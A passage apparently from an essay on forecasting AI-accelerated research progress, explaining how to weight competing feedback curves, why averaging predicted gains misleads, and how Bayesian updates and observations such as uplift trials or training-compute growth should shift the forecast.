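Beyond that point, a forecaster should give weights to several feedback strengths, including at least one below zero. Averaging the levels they predict is a mistake, because the fastest curve dominates the result. With equal weights on the three curves in the example, the average gain is about 1,070-fold after five years, almost all of it from the fastest curve, and infinite after 9.1 years. The predicted dates vary much less. A 1,000-fold gain arrives after 4.5, 6.3 or 9.1 years, so the forecast is a range of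 about four to nine years with a middle value near six.

Forecasters should give some weight to the possibility that all the models are wrong. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project did this in August when he lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model's 70 per cent to 60 per cent.

The last step is to write down in advance which observations would change the weights, and by how much. Suppose each measurement of total efficiency gains has a typical error of a factor of 1.5, and the three curves start with equal weights. If the measured gain after two years is 12-fold, as m = 0.1 predicts, Bayes' rule raises the weight on that curve only from 33 to 44 per cent. If the gain after three years is 55-fold, which also matches that curve, its weight rises to 81 per cent. Forecasters should therefore change their forecasts modestly after two years of surprising data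 and much more after a third.

Several observations could change the weights sooner than efficiency data can. If repeated uplift trials showed that each gain in capability helped research more than the last, the weight on positive feedback should rise. Success on month-long research projects would also raise it, as the superforecasters in METR's pilot said in advance. If progress at Anthropic slowed while its staff used more AI than ever, weight should shift towards zero or negative feedback. If training compute grew less than threefold in a year, the forecaster should switch to the slow input path, regardless of the apparent feedback.
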